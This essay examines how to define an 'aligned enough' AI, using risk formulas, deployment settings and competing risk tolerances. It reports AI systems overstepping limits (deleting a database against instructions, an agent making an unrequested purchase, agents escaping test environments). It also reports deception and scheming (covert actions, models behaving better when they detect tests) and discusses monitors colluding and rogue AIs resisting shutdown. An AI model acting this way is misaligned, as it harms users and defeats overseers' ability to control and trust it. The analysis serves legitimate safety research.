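A single task can be a very misleading test of whether a model is an automated researcher. Claude Sonnet 3.7 was the first model to pass the interview that Leike's team uses to test how well candidates brainstorm about research, at a time when people had only recently been writing most of the team's code by hand. If passing that interview were the definition, Sonnet 3.7 would have counted as an automated researcher in early 2025. Leike also mentions that, around the release of Opus 4.5, Anthropic's alignment managers said informally that they would give up 10 to 25 per cent of their staff to keep their AI tools. That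 is an estimate of how useful the tools were to one team, and it doesn't show whether they could replace any particular person.

Task length is easier to compare across models. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures how long tasks take skilled people and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and its estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was already at least 16 hours. A survey could still include a question about a system that completes month-long projects, but nobody could currently check whether such a system had arrived. Succeeding half the time is also a low standard for work on which safety depends.

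For existing systems, the most definite choice is a specific version of a named model. The early versions of Claude Opus 4 that alarmed Leike were considerably more deceptive than the released version, because Anthropic fixed most of the problem first. For future systems, a named model can only serve as a point of reference.

The middle target seems best defined by tasks. There should be several, to allow for uneven capabilities, and some should have no clear standard of success, since those are the ones in dispute. The definition should also leave out alignment. Carlsmith's target is AI that does the research "safely", and Leike's is a model that his team trusts to do it well. Those are reasonable goals for a project, but asking how hard it is to align a system that is already safe and trusted assumes the answer. The definition should say what the system could do if it tried, for example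 plan, run and interpret a month of alignment experiments as well as an experienced researcher, and leave the respondent to judge how likely it is to try.

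## Where and how the system is used

Even when the model is specified exactly, its residual risk depends on where and how people use it. Suppose a company uses the same coding model in two places. In the finance department, one copy does 500 tasks a month, an engineer reviews every change before it takes effect, and a nightly backup can reverse most damage. In the data centre, 200 copies each do 500 tasks a day, their changes take effect immediately, and they can overwrite the backups. In both places, the model makes an unrequested destructive change about once in 10,000 tasks.

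A rough estimate of the lasting harm is

H = N × q × m × u.

N is the number of tasks, q is the fraction of tasks in which the model misbehaves, m is the fraction of those cases that the checks miss, and u is the fraction of missed cases that nobody can undo. H is the expected number of lasting harms.

The finance department's copy does 6,000 tasks a year. If the engineer misses one bad change in twenty and the backup repairs nine out of ten of those, H = 6,000 × 0.0001 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.003 a year, or about one lasting harm every 330 years. In the data centre, nobody checks the changes first and nobody can restore the data, so m and u are both 1 and H = 100,000 × 0.0001 = 10 lasting harms a day. Most people would call the model aligned enough for the finance department but not for the data centre.

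Treating the formula's four numbers as separate is a simplification. For example, a model with more access has more ways to misbehave, so q probably wouldn't be the same in both places.

### What the system can reach

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people would lose control of an AI system only if it had the ability to undermine control, a tendency to use that ability, and a deployment environment that gave it the opportunity. The report describes the environment by how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can access and what it has permission to do. An AI with access to cloud computing could set up new computing resources for itself or copy its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to another machine. A customer service chatbot lacks those opportunities, even if it has the same tendencies.

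Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, separates access from permission in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025). For example, a system may be able to open a social media site and read posts without having permission to publish any. Apollo recommends giving a system only the access and permissions its task requires. It focuses on access and permissions because researchers disagree about which capabilities could lead to a loss of control and how advanced they would have to be.

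Two incidents in the playbook show why permissions matter. An AI system deleted an entire database after its user told it not to modify the code. OpenAI's Operator agent bought something when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. OpenAI had trained Operator to ask for consent before making purchases, but the training failed in this case. A technical block on payments would probably have prevented the purchase, whatever the model tried to do.

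How critical a setting is depends on more than which organisation uses the system. Apollo compares two military systems, one that scans and transliterates old documents and one that helps select targets. A mistake by the document system is unlikely to kill anyone.

Tight limits also make a system less useful, so its owners have a reason to loosen them. A capable system might persuade a poorly informed user to grant it more access, and Apollo advises developers to plan for this. In 2026, AI agents got out of some test environments that their developers had assumed were isolated, so a system's actual setting may differ from its stated one.

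### Who checks the work, and what people can undo

A person can approve each action in advance, read a log afterwards, or look only when something seems wrong. Apollo notes that a system with permission to run any code on a machine can do so without its overseer's knowledge.

A required check may also be weak in practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did a labelling task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. The engineer in the finance department may miss one in twenty bad changes when she has 25 changes to read in a day, and a much larger share when she has 500.

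Developers increasingly use AI models to check other models. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (March 2026) suggests that AI has arguably passed the level at which humans can reliably supervise it, yet alignment has continued to improve. The essay attributes the improvement to models showing little scheming or collusion, which lets them monitor one another. It calls this low level of scheming and collusion perhaps the most important good news on AI safety so far and says that researchers need to keep tracking it. If a monitoring model began to cover for the model it was watching, m would rise towards 1. Developers might not notice, because scheming is hard to measure in models that can tell when they are being tested.

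Whether people can undo an error depends partly on how fast its effects spread. An error in a power grid, unlike one in a draft report, can spread before anyone understands what happened. Apollo classes a use as high-stakes if a malfunction could have severe effects and if one failure is likely to set off others because the surroundings are complex and leave little time to respond. For a few uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, Apollo thinks people should not deploy AI whatever the benefits and safeguards.

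### The same rate over more episodes

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research published a study of scheming, which means pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing another agenda. They measured covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to the task. They trained OpenAI's o3 model to read a short set of rules against deception and reason about them before acting. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that the rate of covert actions then fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent across 26 evaluations. These contained more than 180 test environments, which different researchers had built separately from the training tasks.

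How reassuring this is depends on how many episodes there will be. An episode is one run of the model on one task.

| Number of episodes | Expected covert actions at 13% | Expected covert actions at 0.4% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13 | 0.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 130,000 | 4,000 |

Someone who runs the trained model 100 times will probably see no covert actions, but a company that runs it a million times should expect 4,000. The untrained model would produce 13 in 100 runs, and the trained model would produce that many in 3,250. A company that made the model thirty times safer and then used it thirty times as much would therefore see roughly as many covert actions as before.

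Small tests can miss rare failures altogether. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that developers usually evaluate a model on hundreds or thousands of queries, while models in use answer billions a day. They write the chance of at least one failure among n queries as

1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) … (1 − qₙ),

where q₁ is the chance that the first query produces the bad behaviour, q₂ the chance that the second does, and so on. If every query has a 0.4 per cent chance, then 100 queries give a 33 per cent chance of at least one failure and 1,000 queries give a 98 per cent chance.

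The chance of failure varies widely between queries, and a few queries often account for much of the risk. Suppose one query in 100,000 always causes a failure and the others never do. A test of 1,000 queries has only about a 1 per cent chance of including a dangerous one, but if a million users each send one query, about ten of them will get a failure.

Jones and colleagues get round this by measuring how likely each test query is to produce the behaviour, even if it doesn't do so on a given try. They then extrapolate from the ten riskiest queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86 per cent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. This is useful for spotting a problem before release, but the margin is wide, and the method assumes that the test queries resemble the ones people will send.

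The anti-scheming tests don't meet that assumption, so the 4,000 in the table is not a forecast for ChatGPT. OpenAI and Apollo designed the tests to bring out hidden misalignment. A request for help with a spreadsheet gives the model little reason to conceal anything, so the rate in such conversations could be far below 0.4 per cent.

It could also be higher, because models can sometimes tell that they are in a test. A model schemed more when the researchers removed thoughts about being tested from its written reasoning, and less when they added such thoughts. The anti-scheming training also made the models more aware of being tested. Some of the fall to 0.4 per cent may therefore have happened because the model recognised tests and behaved better in them.

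OpenAI also tested the effect of the training in conversations representative of real use, with prompts that might tempt a model to deceive, for instance by claiming to have improved a user's code when it hadn't. Deception fell from 31.4 per cent to 14.2 per cent. It was measured with a different method, so we can't compare these figures with the others. OpenAI doesn't fully understand why the improvement was smaller.

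A count of covert actions also doesn't measure how much harm they would do. Hiding a failed calculation from a student and hiding it from a reactor operator each count as one covert action, but the second could do much more harm. OpenAI thinks that models in use today have little opportunity to cause serious harm by scheming, and expects this to change as people give them longer and more important tasks.

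### One researcher or thousands

Running more copies of a model adds episodes, but it might also create risks that no single copy has. A commenter on *Could We Automate AI Alignment Research?* argued that people could safely run one roughly human-level AI researcher at about human speed without understanding how it works inside. But if they ran a great many at many times human speed, things that hardly matter in one system could turn the whole collection away from its goal. The commenter thinks people could avoid this only by understanding why the collection as a whole pursues the goal they gave it.

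McAleese replied that he wasn't too worried, because running more copies increases the amount of work done without improving its quality much. OpenAI made GPT-4 by training a new model rather than combining copies of GPT-3, and he considers GPT-4 more dangerous than ten copies of GPT-3. Companies achieve more than any one employee, but he doesn't consider them superintelligent. He thinks using many weaker AIs would probably be safer than using one very capable AI, if they could do the same job.

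The commenter replied that anyone who needs just one human-level researcher can hire a person. The plan is attractive because it would use many such systems, so its supporters have to explain why the whole system would be safe at that scale. The commenter's example was zero-day vulnerabilities, software flaws unknown to anyone who could fix them. One human-level system might find an important one every couple of months. Thousands of faster systems could read through the code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, find thousands of flaws and break into almost everything.

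McAleese's reply doesn't address this example, because finding thousands of flaws takes more work, not better work. His comparison with GPT-3 also uses a model that could do little damage however many copies were running. If one copy can't find a serious vulnerability, ten copies probably won't either, but once one copy can, the number of copies matters a great deal.

A group of human-level AIs might not start cooperating against people, and McAleese fairly points out that nobody has shown a group of models acquiring a dangerous goal that its members lack. But copies of one model could cause harm without cooperating if they all made the same mistakes, as Bowkis and colleagues expect them to.

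The essay *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* treats the same numbers as an advantage. It imagines 10,000 emulations of the most competent and trustworthy researchers, running at ten times human speed, who would do 100,000 researcher-years of work in a year. At that rate, they would match Dearnaley's highest estimate for all alignment work so far, 27,000 person-years, in a little over three months.

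People would still have to check this work. At the rate McAleese considered realistic, one hour of checking for every hundred hours of research, this would take 1,000 full-time reviewers, and fewer reviewers would miss more errors. The essay also assumes that the researchers are trustworthy, but the commenter doubted that a large group would be. So someone who says an automated researcher would be fairly safe may be imagining one assistant in a laboratory, while someone who disagrees may be imagining 10,000.

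### When other developers deploy too

Other companies' systems are part of the setting because they affect how carefully a company runs its own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions the expectation that early adopters will gain a lasting advantage. It warns that companies may face pressure to spend less on safeguards, such as limited permissions, that are expensive or slow to develop.

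Suppose a bank has a person approve every payment its AI system proposes. A competitor stops doing this and processes loans in half the time. If the bank also drops its approvals, a larger fraction of errors will get through, even though the model hasn't changed. Any estimate of residual risk that assumed human approval would be out of date.

*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* argues that models have become better aligned, but not by enough to match the higher stakes of the work people now give them. It also argues that developers can't leave the rest of the problem to automated researchers, partly because companies will keep putting AI into riskier positions in the meantime.

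Competition also makes it harder to stop the use of a faulty system. A company that discovers a fault can switch off its own system, but its customers may move to a competitor whose system has the same fault. However, if several developers have capable systems, some of those systems can help detect attacks by the others.

### Whether developers can fail and try again

Transformer reports that Garriga-Alonso thinks developers can learn from repeated failures because he doesn't expect any new model to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that nobody could stop it. His reasons are that new models need a lot of capital and improve fairly slowly during training, and that progress so far has been extremely smooth. In *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* he says he is fairly, though not fully, convinced that alignment will happen by default. Leike also expects gradual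 progress. In *Alignment is not solved* he writes that the automated alignment researcher will come from many small improvements to existing models, so developers can improve their safeguards step by step alongside the models.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, expects developers to get only one critical attempt, as the steam-engine essayist does. Transformer names him among those who still fear that developers won't have enough time to iterate before artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) arrives. He isn't asking for perfection, and explains in *AGI Ruin* that by "lethally difficult" he doesn't mean that it is hard to achieve provable alignment or to give a superintelligence exactly human values.

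Part of this dispute is about the setting, because developers can try again only after a failure that people notice, survive and can repair. They could try again with the coding assistant in the finance department, but might not be able to with thousands of fast copies of the same model that had access to cloud computing.

The value of a second chance depends on how many failures are recoverable. Suppose each new model has a 20 per cent chance of a serious alignment failure and developers release ten models. They should expect two failures on average. If every failure is recoverable, the failures do harm but developers learn from them. If one failure in ten is unrecoverable, each release has a 2 per cent chance of disaster, and the chance of at least one disaster over ten releases is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 per cent. Garriga-Alonso could be right that developers will recover from nearly all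 their failures, and Yudkowsky could still be right that a single unrecoverable failure would be enough to cause disaster.

Published scenarios in which people lose control of AI include both kinds. Apollo reviewed them and found 12 concrete enough to compare. In eight, people could eventually contain the damage, often with enormous losses, and in the other four they couldn't. This split reflects what writers chose to describe and isn't evidence of which outcome is more likely.

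Changing the setting wouldn't settle the whole dispute. McAleese thinks developers can probably work by trial and error with systems below human level but may not be able to above it. Hubinger agrees with Garriga-Alonso that a single new model is unlikely to be able to take over the world directly, but he worries that a misaligned model could help design its successor. That worry would remain even if people had limited the model's permissions and could switch it off, because they wouldn't know they needed to switch it off. Leike warns that AI research is beginning to speed itself up, which might leave little time to work out how to align superintelligence.

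Asking both sides about the same setting would help clarify where they disagree. Suppose a company runs 100 copies of a human-level researcher with no internet connection, people review every experiment before it runs, and anyone on the team can stop the work. If Yudkowsky thought this was about as safe as Garriga-Alonso did, much of their disagreement would be about whether developers will keep to such conditions. If he still expected disaster, they would be disagreeing about what the system could do under those conditions.

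## How much remaining risk counts as aligned enough

Even if Yudkowsky and Garriga-Alonso both put the chance of a disaster in that laboratory at 2 per cent, one of them might accept the risk and the other might not. Yudkowsky, Carlsmith and the computer scientist Stuart Russell have each said how much risk they would accept, and their answers differ greatly.

### Three standards

Yudkowsky expects disaster, but his standard for alignment is lenient. In his 2022 list of reasons for expecting disaster, he imagines a powerful AI that carries out a "pivotal act", a single huge task that stops everyone else from building an unaligned AI. He would accept such a system if it had a less than 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. He would count alignment as solved if anyone at all survived.

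Russell, who teaches at UC Berkeley and co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, compares AI with nuclear power in an interview with Whitworth (2025), *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*. He takes one in ten million a year as the acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown. Extinction is worse, so he puts its acceptable chance at between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He concludes that AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow. Transformer quotes a rounder version of this claim, that companies need to make their systems "millions of times safer".

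Carlsmith describes an outcome and attaches no probability to it. In the first essay of his series on the alignment problem, Carlsmith says that people fail at alignment if they lose control of AI. They solve the problem for superintelligence if they meet four conditions:

- Safety: they avoid a loss of control.
- Benefits: they get access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI.
- Creation: they build superintelligent AI agents.
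- Elicitation: they become able to draw out those agents' main beneficial capabilities safely.

He uses "loss of control" to mean that rogue AIs end up as the dominant actors on the planet, with people sidelined or dead. An AI has gone rogue if it seeks power in ways that neither its user nor its designer intended, for example by resisting shutdown or escaping from the computers it is meant to run on. The definition excludes cases where people voluntarily hand power to AIs or a dictator orders an AI general to invade a neighbour, though the results may be terrible. The Benefits condition requires only access to the benefits, so it is still met if people could use a superintelligence to cure cancer but decide not to.

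People can avoid failure without meeting all four conditions. They have "avoided" the problem if they never build superintelligent agents, and "handled" it if they build them but can only use them safely for a few things, such as mathematics. Either way, they might still get most of the benefits from other sources, such as narrower systems or AIs only somewhat better than humans. Carlsmith calls safety without the benefits a "costly non-failure" and thinks people should take it if necessary.

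He also lists five stricter standards that he doesn't adopt.

| Standard | What it would require |
|---|---|
| Safety at all scales | People can go on to build the most powerful AI possible, safely |
| Fully competitive safety | They can do so while keeping up with the most reckless developers |
| Permanent safety | Nobody ever loses control of AI |
| Near-term safety | Nobody loses control in roughly the first few decades |
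| Complete alignment | AIs fully share the values people would endorse after ideal reflection |

His reason is that anyone who meets the four conditions will have safe, superintelligent help with whatever remains. He accepts the strange consequence that one developer could solve the alignment problem while another developer's rogue AI was about to take over the world.

The definition also doesn't specify how likely failure can be beforehand. A developer who took a 40 per cent risk of losing control but kept it would have met the Safety condition. The Elicitation condition might rule this out, since it requires being able to use the system safely, but we would need to know how small a chance of rogue behaviour counts as safe.

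The three standards also differ in which events they rule out. If rogue AIs took over but kept everyone alive, Carlsmith would call it a failure, but it would not violate Yudkowsky's standard, which concerns only deaths. If a superintelligence killed two billion people by faithfully carrying out a general's orders, that would far exceed Yudkowsky's limit on deaths but would not be a loss of control.

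| | Yudkowsky | Russell | Carlsmith |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | An AI that can do a pivotal act | Advanced AI in general | Superintelligent agents |
| Harm | More than a billion deaths | Human extinction | Rogue AIs become dominant |
| Period | The task | A year | Until someone has safe access to the benefits |
| Highest acceptable chance | Just under 50% | One in 100 million to one in a billion | Not stated |

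Whitworth reports three company heads' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe. Amodei put it at 25 per cent, Elon Musk at 20 per cent and Google's Sundar Pichai at 10 per cent. If these figures are right for a system doing Yudkowsky's task, all three are well within his limit but exceed Russell's by a factor of millions.

### A harm, a unit and a period

The factor of millions depends on the period the company heads' 10 per cent risk covers, which nobody stated. Russell's limit is one in 100 million per year, while the company heads gave a single chance with no end date. Dividing 10 per cent by Russell's limit gives ten million, the factor in Koch's account of Russell's argument, *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*. If the 10 per cent covers ten years, it amounts to about 1 per cent a year, and the factor falls to one million. The factors Russell gave Whitworth both imply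 a present risk of about 0.1 per cent a year, which the 10 per cent would match only if it covered about a century.

Russell's starting point varies too. In Koch's account, people accept a one-in-a-million annual chance of a meltdown, ten times the figure in Whitworth's. Russell's choice to make the limit for extinction only ten to a hundred times stricter is also a matter of judgement. If a bad meltdown killed 10,000 people, extinction would kill 800,000 times as many. Starting from Whitworth's figure, keeping expected deaths equal would mean limiting the chance of extinction to about one in eight trillion a year. By that measure Russell's standard is lenient towards AI, even though it sounds extremely strict.

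To compare risk figures we need to know the harm, the unit and the period. Suppose a developer reports a residual risk of 0.1 per cent per system per year, and that people run 20 such systems for ten years. That makes 200 system-years. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%.

If the systems share the cause of any failure, so that in a given year either all of them fail or none does, the 20 systems behave like one and the chance is

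1 − 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 1%.

The risks in different years can also be correlated. If a shared flaw would appear either in the first year or never, the chance over the decade is only 0.1 per cent.

The lower figures aren't necessarily more reassuring. Over the decade, the expected number of failing systems is 0.2 whether they fail independently or all fail together in a given year. Independent failures are spread out, while a shared cause gives a 1 per cent chance that all 20 systems fail at once. Independent failures are worse if one failed system is enough for a catastrophe, but a shared cause is much worse if 19 working systems could contain one that had failed, because no working systems would be left to do so.

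The unit can mislead just as much. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reviews the limits that regulators use in other industries, including US aviation, where a failure that would prevent a safe landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. The strict end of Russell's range is a similar number, but it is for a year and covers all of AI. A million copies of an AI system running day and night would complete 8.76 billion hours in a year. If each copy only just met the aviation limit, we would expect about nine failures in that time.

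Regulators also have to decide how many kinds of accident a limit covers. For rocket launches, US regulators used to set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers: explosive debris, toxic release and blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three. The new limit is more than three times as large, but the old ones added up to 90 in a million, so the overall standard barely changed. A limit for "misalignment" should therefore be larger than one for "misalignment that leads to a cyberattack", even if the person setting them is equally cautious about both.

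Koessler and colleagues suggest that a 12-month period for risk limits might suit AI companies, because it fits the business year. They point out that this would exclude harms that take longer, such as a project to develop a biological weapon over several years. The same problem would affect Bowkis and colleagues' scenario, in which people trust a mistaken safety assessment and the next generation of systems causes the harm. A limit that covers only the first year could leave out this risk even if it were large.

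### Does a stricter tolerance make alignment much harder?

Yudkowsky thinks practically all the difficulty of alignment lies in making everyone's death less than certain. Once developers have managed that, he expects them to get the risk below 5 per cent with only slightly more effort. If he is right, people who accept different levels of risk should rate the difficulty almost the same. But if each further tenfold reduction in risk takes a lot of work, a difficulty rating means little unless we know how much risk the rater accepts.

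We can write a simple version of both positions as

D = F + k × log₁₀(1/r).

D is the effort required and r is the tolerance. F is the fixed effort of finding a method that works at all, and k is the effort needed for each tenfold reduction in risk after that. The logarithm counts these reductions, so it is 1 for a tolerance of 10 per cent, 2 for 1 per cent and 8 for one in 100 million. The numbers below are invented and are in person-years.

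| Tolerance | Method expensive, reliability cheap (F = 50,000, k = 500) | Method cheap, reliability expensive (F = 5,000, k = 10,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50,150 | 8,000 |
| 5% | 50,650 | 18,000 |
| One in 100 million | 54,000 | 85,000 |

Moving from Yudkowsky's tolerance to Russell's adds about 8 per cent to the work if the middle column is right, and multiplies it by more than ten if the last column is right. Someone who believes the middle column will call alignment harder than someone who believes the last one if both accept a 50 per cent risk, but easier if both insist on one in 100 million.

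Yudkowsky doesn't give a detailed argument for his claim, but it fits what he says about why alignment is hard. He thinks people lack a few simple ideas that work robustly, and that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future they could build an aligned superintelligence in about six months. If he's right, the hard part is finding those ideas, and systems built with them would be reliable.

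Greenblatt, the Redwood Research scientist, expects effort to reduce risk more gradually. Transformer quotes him as saying that "risk is very elastic to how much people try", and he has written that political will for international coordination and heavy investment in safety could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7 per cent. That would be well within Yudkowsky's tolerance, but the risk would have to fall by a further factor of seven million to meet Russell's standard.

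Cryptography is one field that does resemble Yudkowsky's picture. The hard part is designing a cipher with no shortcut for the attacker. After that, each binary digit added to the key doubles the work of trying every possible key, so making that work ten times greater takes between three and four more digits. But a longer key doesn't help if attackers steal it or trick somebody into revealing it, so even in cryptography, extra reliability is easy to get only against the kind of attack that the designers understood.

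Safety engineering more often looks like the last column. Steam engines, as Dearnaley noted, were useful long before they were safe. The Space Shuttle flew 135 missions over 30 years, and two of them, about one in 70, killed everyone on board. Its engineers had the knowledge from Apollo and a great deal of money, but the Shuttle was still far less safe than an airliner.

Regulators' rules also suggest that reducing risk further usually costs something. Many set an upper limit, above which a risk is unacceptable, and a lower one, below which operators don't have to do more. Between the two, operators must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which normally means making improvements until the cost of the next one is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. According to Koessler and colleagues, the UK nuclear regulator considers a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable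 above one in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. If reducing the risk from the upper limit to the lower one were almost free, regulators would have little need for a rule about when to stop.

Proving that a system's risk is very low can be harder than making it that low. With testing alone, engineers would need about three billion hours without a failure, or around 340,000 years on one machine, to be 95 per cent confident that a system fails less than once in a billion hours. They can instead combine less reliable parts. Three independent systems that each fail once in a thousand hours will all fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours, which makes the last few factors of ten fairly easy to reach. But this calculation only works if nothing can disable all three at once, and AI safeguards that rely on copies of the same model might well share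 a weakness.

These fields learned much of this from accidents. *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (Starr, 1969) describes societies as having reached an acceptable balance between the benefits and costs of technology by trial, error and correction. Developers can still use trial and error with coding agents, so each tenfold reduction in risk will probably involve some losses, as it did in other industries.

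The evidence is much weaker for superintelligence. If developers get only one critical attempt, they can't reduce the risk by learning from a series of accidents, so they will need a method that works with a large margin the first time. Such a method might be very reliable, as Yudkowsky expects. But his claim also requires that partly successful methods be rare, and we can't tell from the history of boilers and rockets whether they are. Several researchers think existing methods already make catastrophe unlikely, and they have no reason to believe that the first step takes the most work.

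### Acceptable compared with what?

Choosing the right tolerance is a separate problem, which researchers have worked on for other technologies since the 1960s. Starr's paper was one of the first attempts. He assumed that the risks people already live with reveal what they find acceptable, and looked at the records for activities such as flying, driving and hunting. He concluded that people accept risks roughly a thousand times greater when they choose an activity than when somebody else imposes it on them.

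Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues tested this in 1978 by directly asking members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to rate the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies and say how safe each should be. The members considered most of the existing risks too high. This is a serious problem for Starr's method, because people can live with a risk without approving of it. The members' judgements also depended on things a death rate doesn't measure, mainly how much dread the risk inspired and how little people knew about it. When other researchers repeated the study with Americans almost 40 years later, the order of the risks had hardly changed and dread mattered even more.

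Extinction through AI would presumably inspire a lot of dread, and most people exposed to the risk have not chosen it. Russell makes the second point in Whitworth's interview, where he asks what right developers have to risk everyone's extinction without asking them. By Starr's reasoning, tolerance for such a risk should be closer to tolerance for the risk from nuclear power stations than for the risk of mountaineering.

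In 1981 Fischhoff and four colleagues argued in a book, *Acceptable Risk*, that people should not start by looking for an acceptable level of risk. People choose between options, each of which has some risk among its consequences. A risk that is acceptable when the alternative is worse may be unacceptable once a better option is available. In a later proposal, also titled *Acceptable Risk*, Fischhoff argues that regulators need to consider a technology's benefits along with its risks for their decisions to be logically defensible, and that the risks and advantages of the alternatives matter too.

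Suppose someone simply compares expected benefits with expected losses. She should go ahead with a system if its risk p satisfies

p < p₀ + (B − B₀) / L.

Here p₀ is the risk of the same disaster if she chooses the alternative, B and B₀ are the benefits of going ahead and of the alternative, and L is how bad the disaster would be. The right-hand side is her tolerance. If the alternative carries no risk of disaster and the extra benefits of going ahead are worth a thousandth of L, her tolerance is 0.1 per cent. If the extra benefits are the same but the alternative has a 95 per cent chance of disaster, her tolerance is 95.1 per cent.

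This explains much of the difference between Yudkowsky and Russell. Yudkowsky assumes that if one careful developer doesn't act, several others will have the power to destroy the world within about two years, and one of them will use it. A 50 per cent chance of a billion deaths is much better than almost certain extinction. Russell wants governments to stop the race, so he compares AI with a world in which nobody builds an uncontrolled superintelligence. They might well accept the same risk if they compared it with the same alternative. Part of their apparent difference in risk tolerance is therefore a disagreement about whether governments can stop AI companies.

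Carlsmith's categories add more options to the choice. If narrower systems could supply most of the benefits, then B − B₀ is small and building superintelligent agents is hard to justify at almost any level of risk. US regulators compared nuclear power with coal, its main competitor for generating electricity. For superintelligence, it isn't obvious whether the alternative is a pause, a weaker AI or somebody else's superintelligence.

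Expected value isn't the only reasonable rule. It would allow a developer to impose a large risk on people who get little of the benefit, as long as total expected benefits exceeded total expected harms. Many regulators separately limit the risk to any one person, which gives some protection against this.

The simplest way to avoid such calculations is to copy a limit from another industry, as Russell does. Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators seem to have done the same, and that many use a limit of one in a million per person per year. Regulators agree much less about large accidents. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, British rules on transporting dangerous substances treat a risk of one in 10,000 a year as unacceptable and one in a million as acceptable. Under Swiss rules for fixed installations and tunnels, those limits are one in a billion and one in 100 billion.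 A company that copied the British limits for AI would accept 100,000 times as much risk as one that copied the Swiss limits.

*Risk Within Reason* gives a reason to distrust both. It argues that society overreacts to some risks and practically ignores others, giving too much weight to unlikely but striking dangers and to hard-to-estimate dangers from new technologies. If so, an existing limit may reflect which accidents made the news. In *Perspectives on Risk Perceptions*, Cole and Withey (1981) doubted that anyone could identify a "socially acceptable" threshold.

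Shipping regulators have tried to calculate a risk limit from benefits. They took airline revenue per death as a measure of aviation's benefit and applied the same ratio to ships. Koessler and colleagues point out that this would work badly for AI, because a fundamental scientific advance might never appear in the revenue of the company that made it possible.

### Thresholds for AI

AI companies have mostly avoided saying how much risk they will accept. Koessler and colleagues distinguish a risk threshold, which limits how likely and how severe a harm may be, from a capability threshold, which specifies what a model must be able to do before the company adds safeguards. By 2024, companies had published capability thresholds but did not appear to have clear limits on risk. Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies set a risk threshold first, use it to choose capability thresholds, and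 rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to train or release a model.

Suppose a company will accept a 0.01 per cent chance per year that a research system kills more than 1,000 people through sabotage. It estimates a 5 per cent chance that the system attempts serious sabotage in a year, a 2 per cent chance that monitoring misses the attempt, and a 10 per cent chance that a missed attempt causes the harm. The risk is then

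0.05 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.0001,

which is exactly 0.01 per cent. If a more capable system could get past the monitor 20 per cent of the time, the risk would be ten times too high. The company could therefore test how often each new model gets past its monitor, and add safeguards before releasing any model that does so more than one time in 50.

The 5 per cent figure is the weak point. Koessler and colleagues say that estimating risk from AI is extremely hard, because there have been few incidents to learn from and nobody understands well how the systems work or why they fail. Companies would also have an incentive to produce low estimates, which might be harder to do if separate outside assessors estimated each step without seeing how their answers combine. Koessler and colleagues suggest that for now a risk threshold should inform decisions but not determine them, for instance by requiring a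 company to notify its board or a regulator when it exceeds the limit.

Capability thresholds make more sense for misuse than for misalignment. A model that can't help make a weapon won't do so for anyone who asks. But two equally capable models can carry very different misalignment risks if one is more inclined to deceive its overseers.

Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) promise to define measurable tiers for each serious risk, including loss of control. They must base the tiers on a model's capabilities, and may add its propensities or an estimate of risk. They must also leave a safety margin and justify the level of risk they accept. But each company chooses its own limit, so two signatories could comply with very different ones.

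OpenAI comes closer to a risk threshold in the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide which models need extra safeguards. The framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Safeguards are supposed to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of this harm, but the framework gives no acceptable probability. Russell's standard does include a probability, though it depends on a loose comparison.

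Russell has also proposed rules that need no estimate of risk. In the *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), prepared for a US Senate forum, he says that "safe" is too general and ill-defined to serve as a requirement. He would at least make developers prove that their systems will not do certain plainly unacceptable things, such as copying themselves, breaking into other computers or defaming real people. Developers would have to withdraw any system that crossed one of these red lines. Such rules pass the clairvoyance test much more easily than "aligned enough" does. Taken literally, though, they allow no failures. A system that answers a billion queries a day, with a one-in-ten-billion chance of defaming someone in each answer, would break them about 36 times a year. Russell says that meeting the rules would be necessary for safety but not sufficient.

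Competition makes it harder for companies to keep to the limits they set for themselves. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic has dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. In the formula, the company now counts the risk from its rivals in p₀. That is a coherent way to decide, but Koessler and colleagues had warned that if every company treats the risk from its competitors' expected systems as part of the background, each can behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

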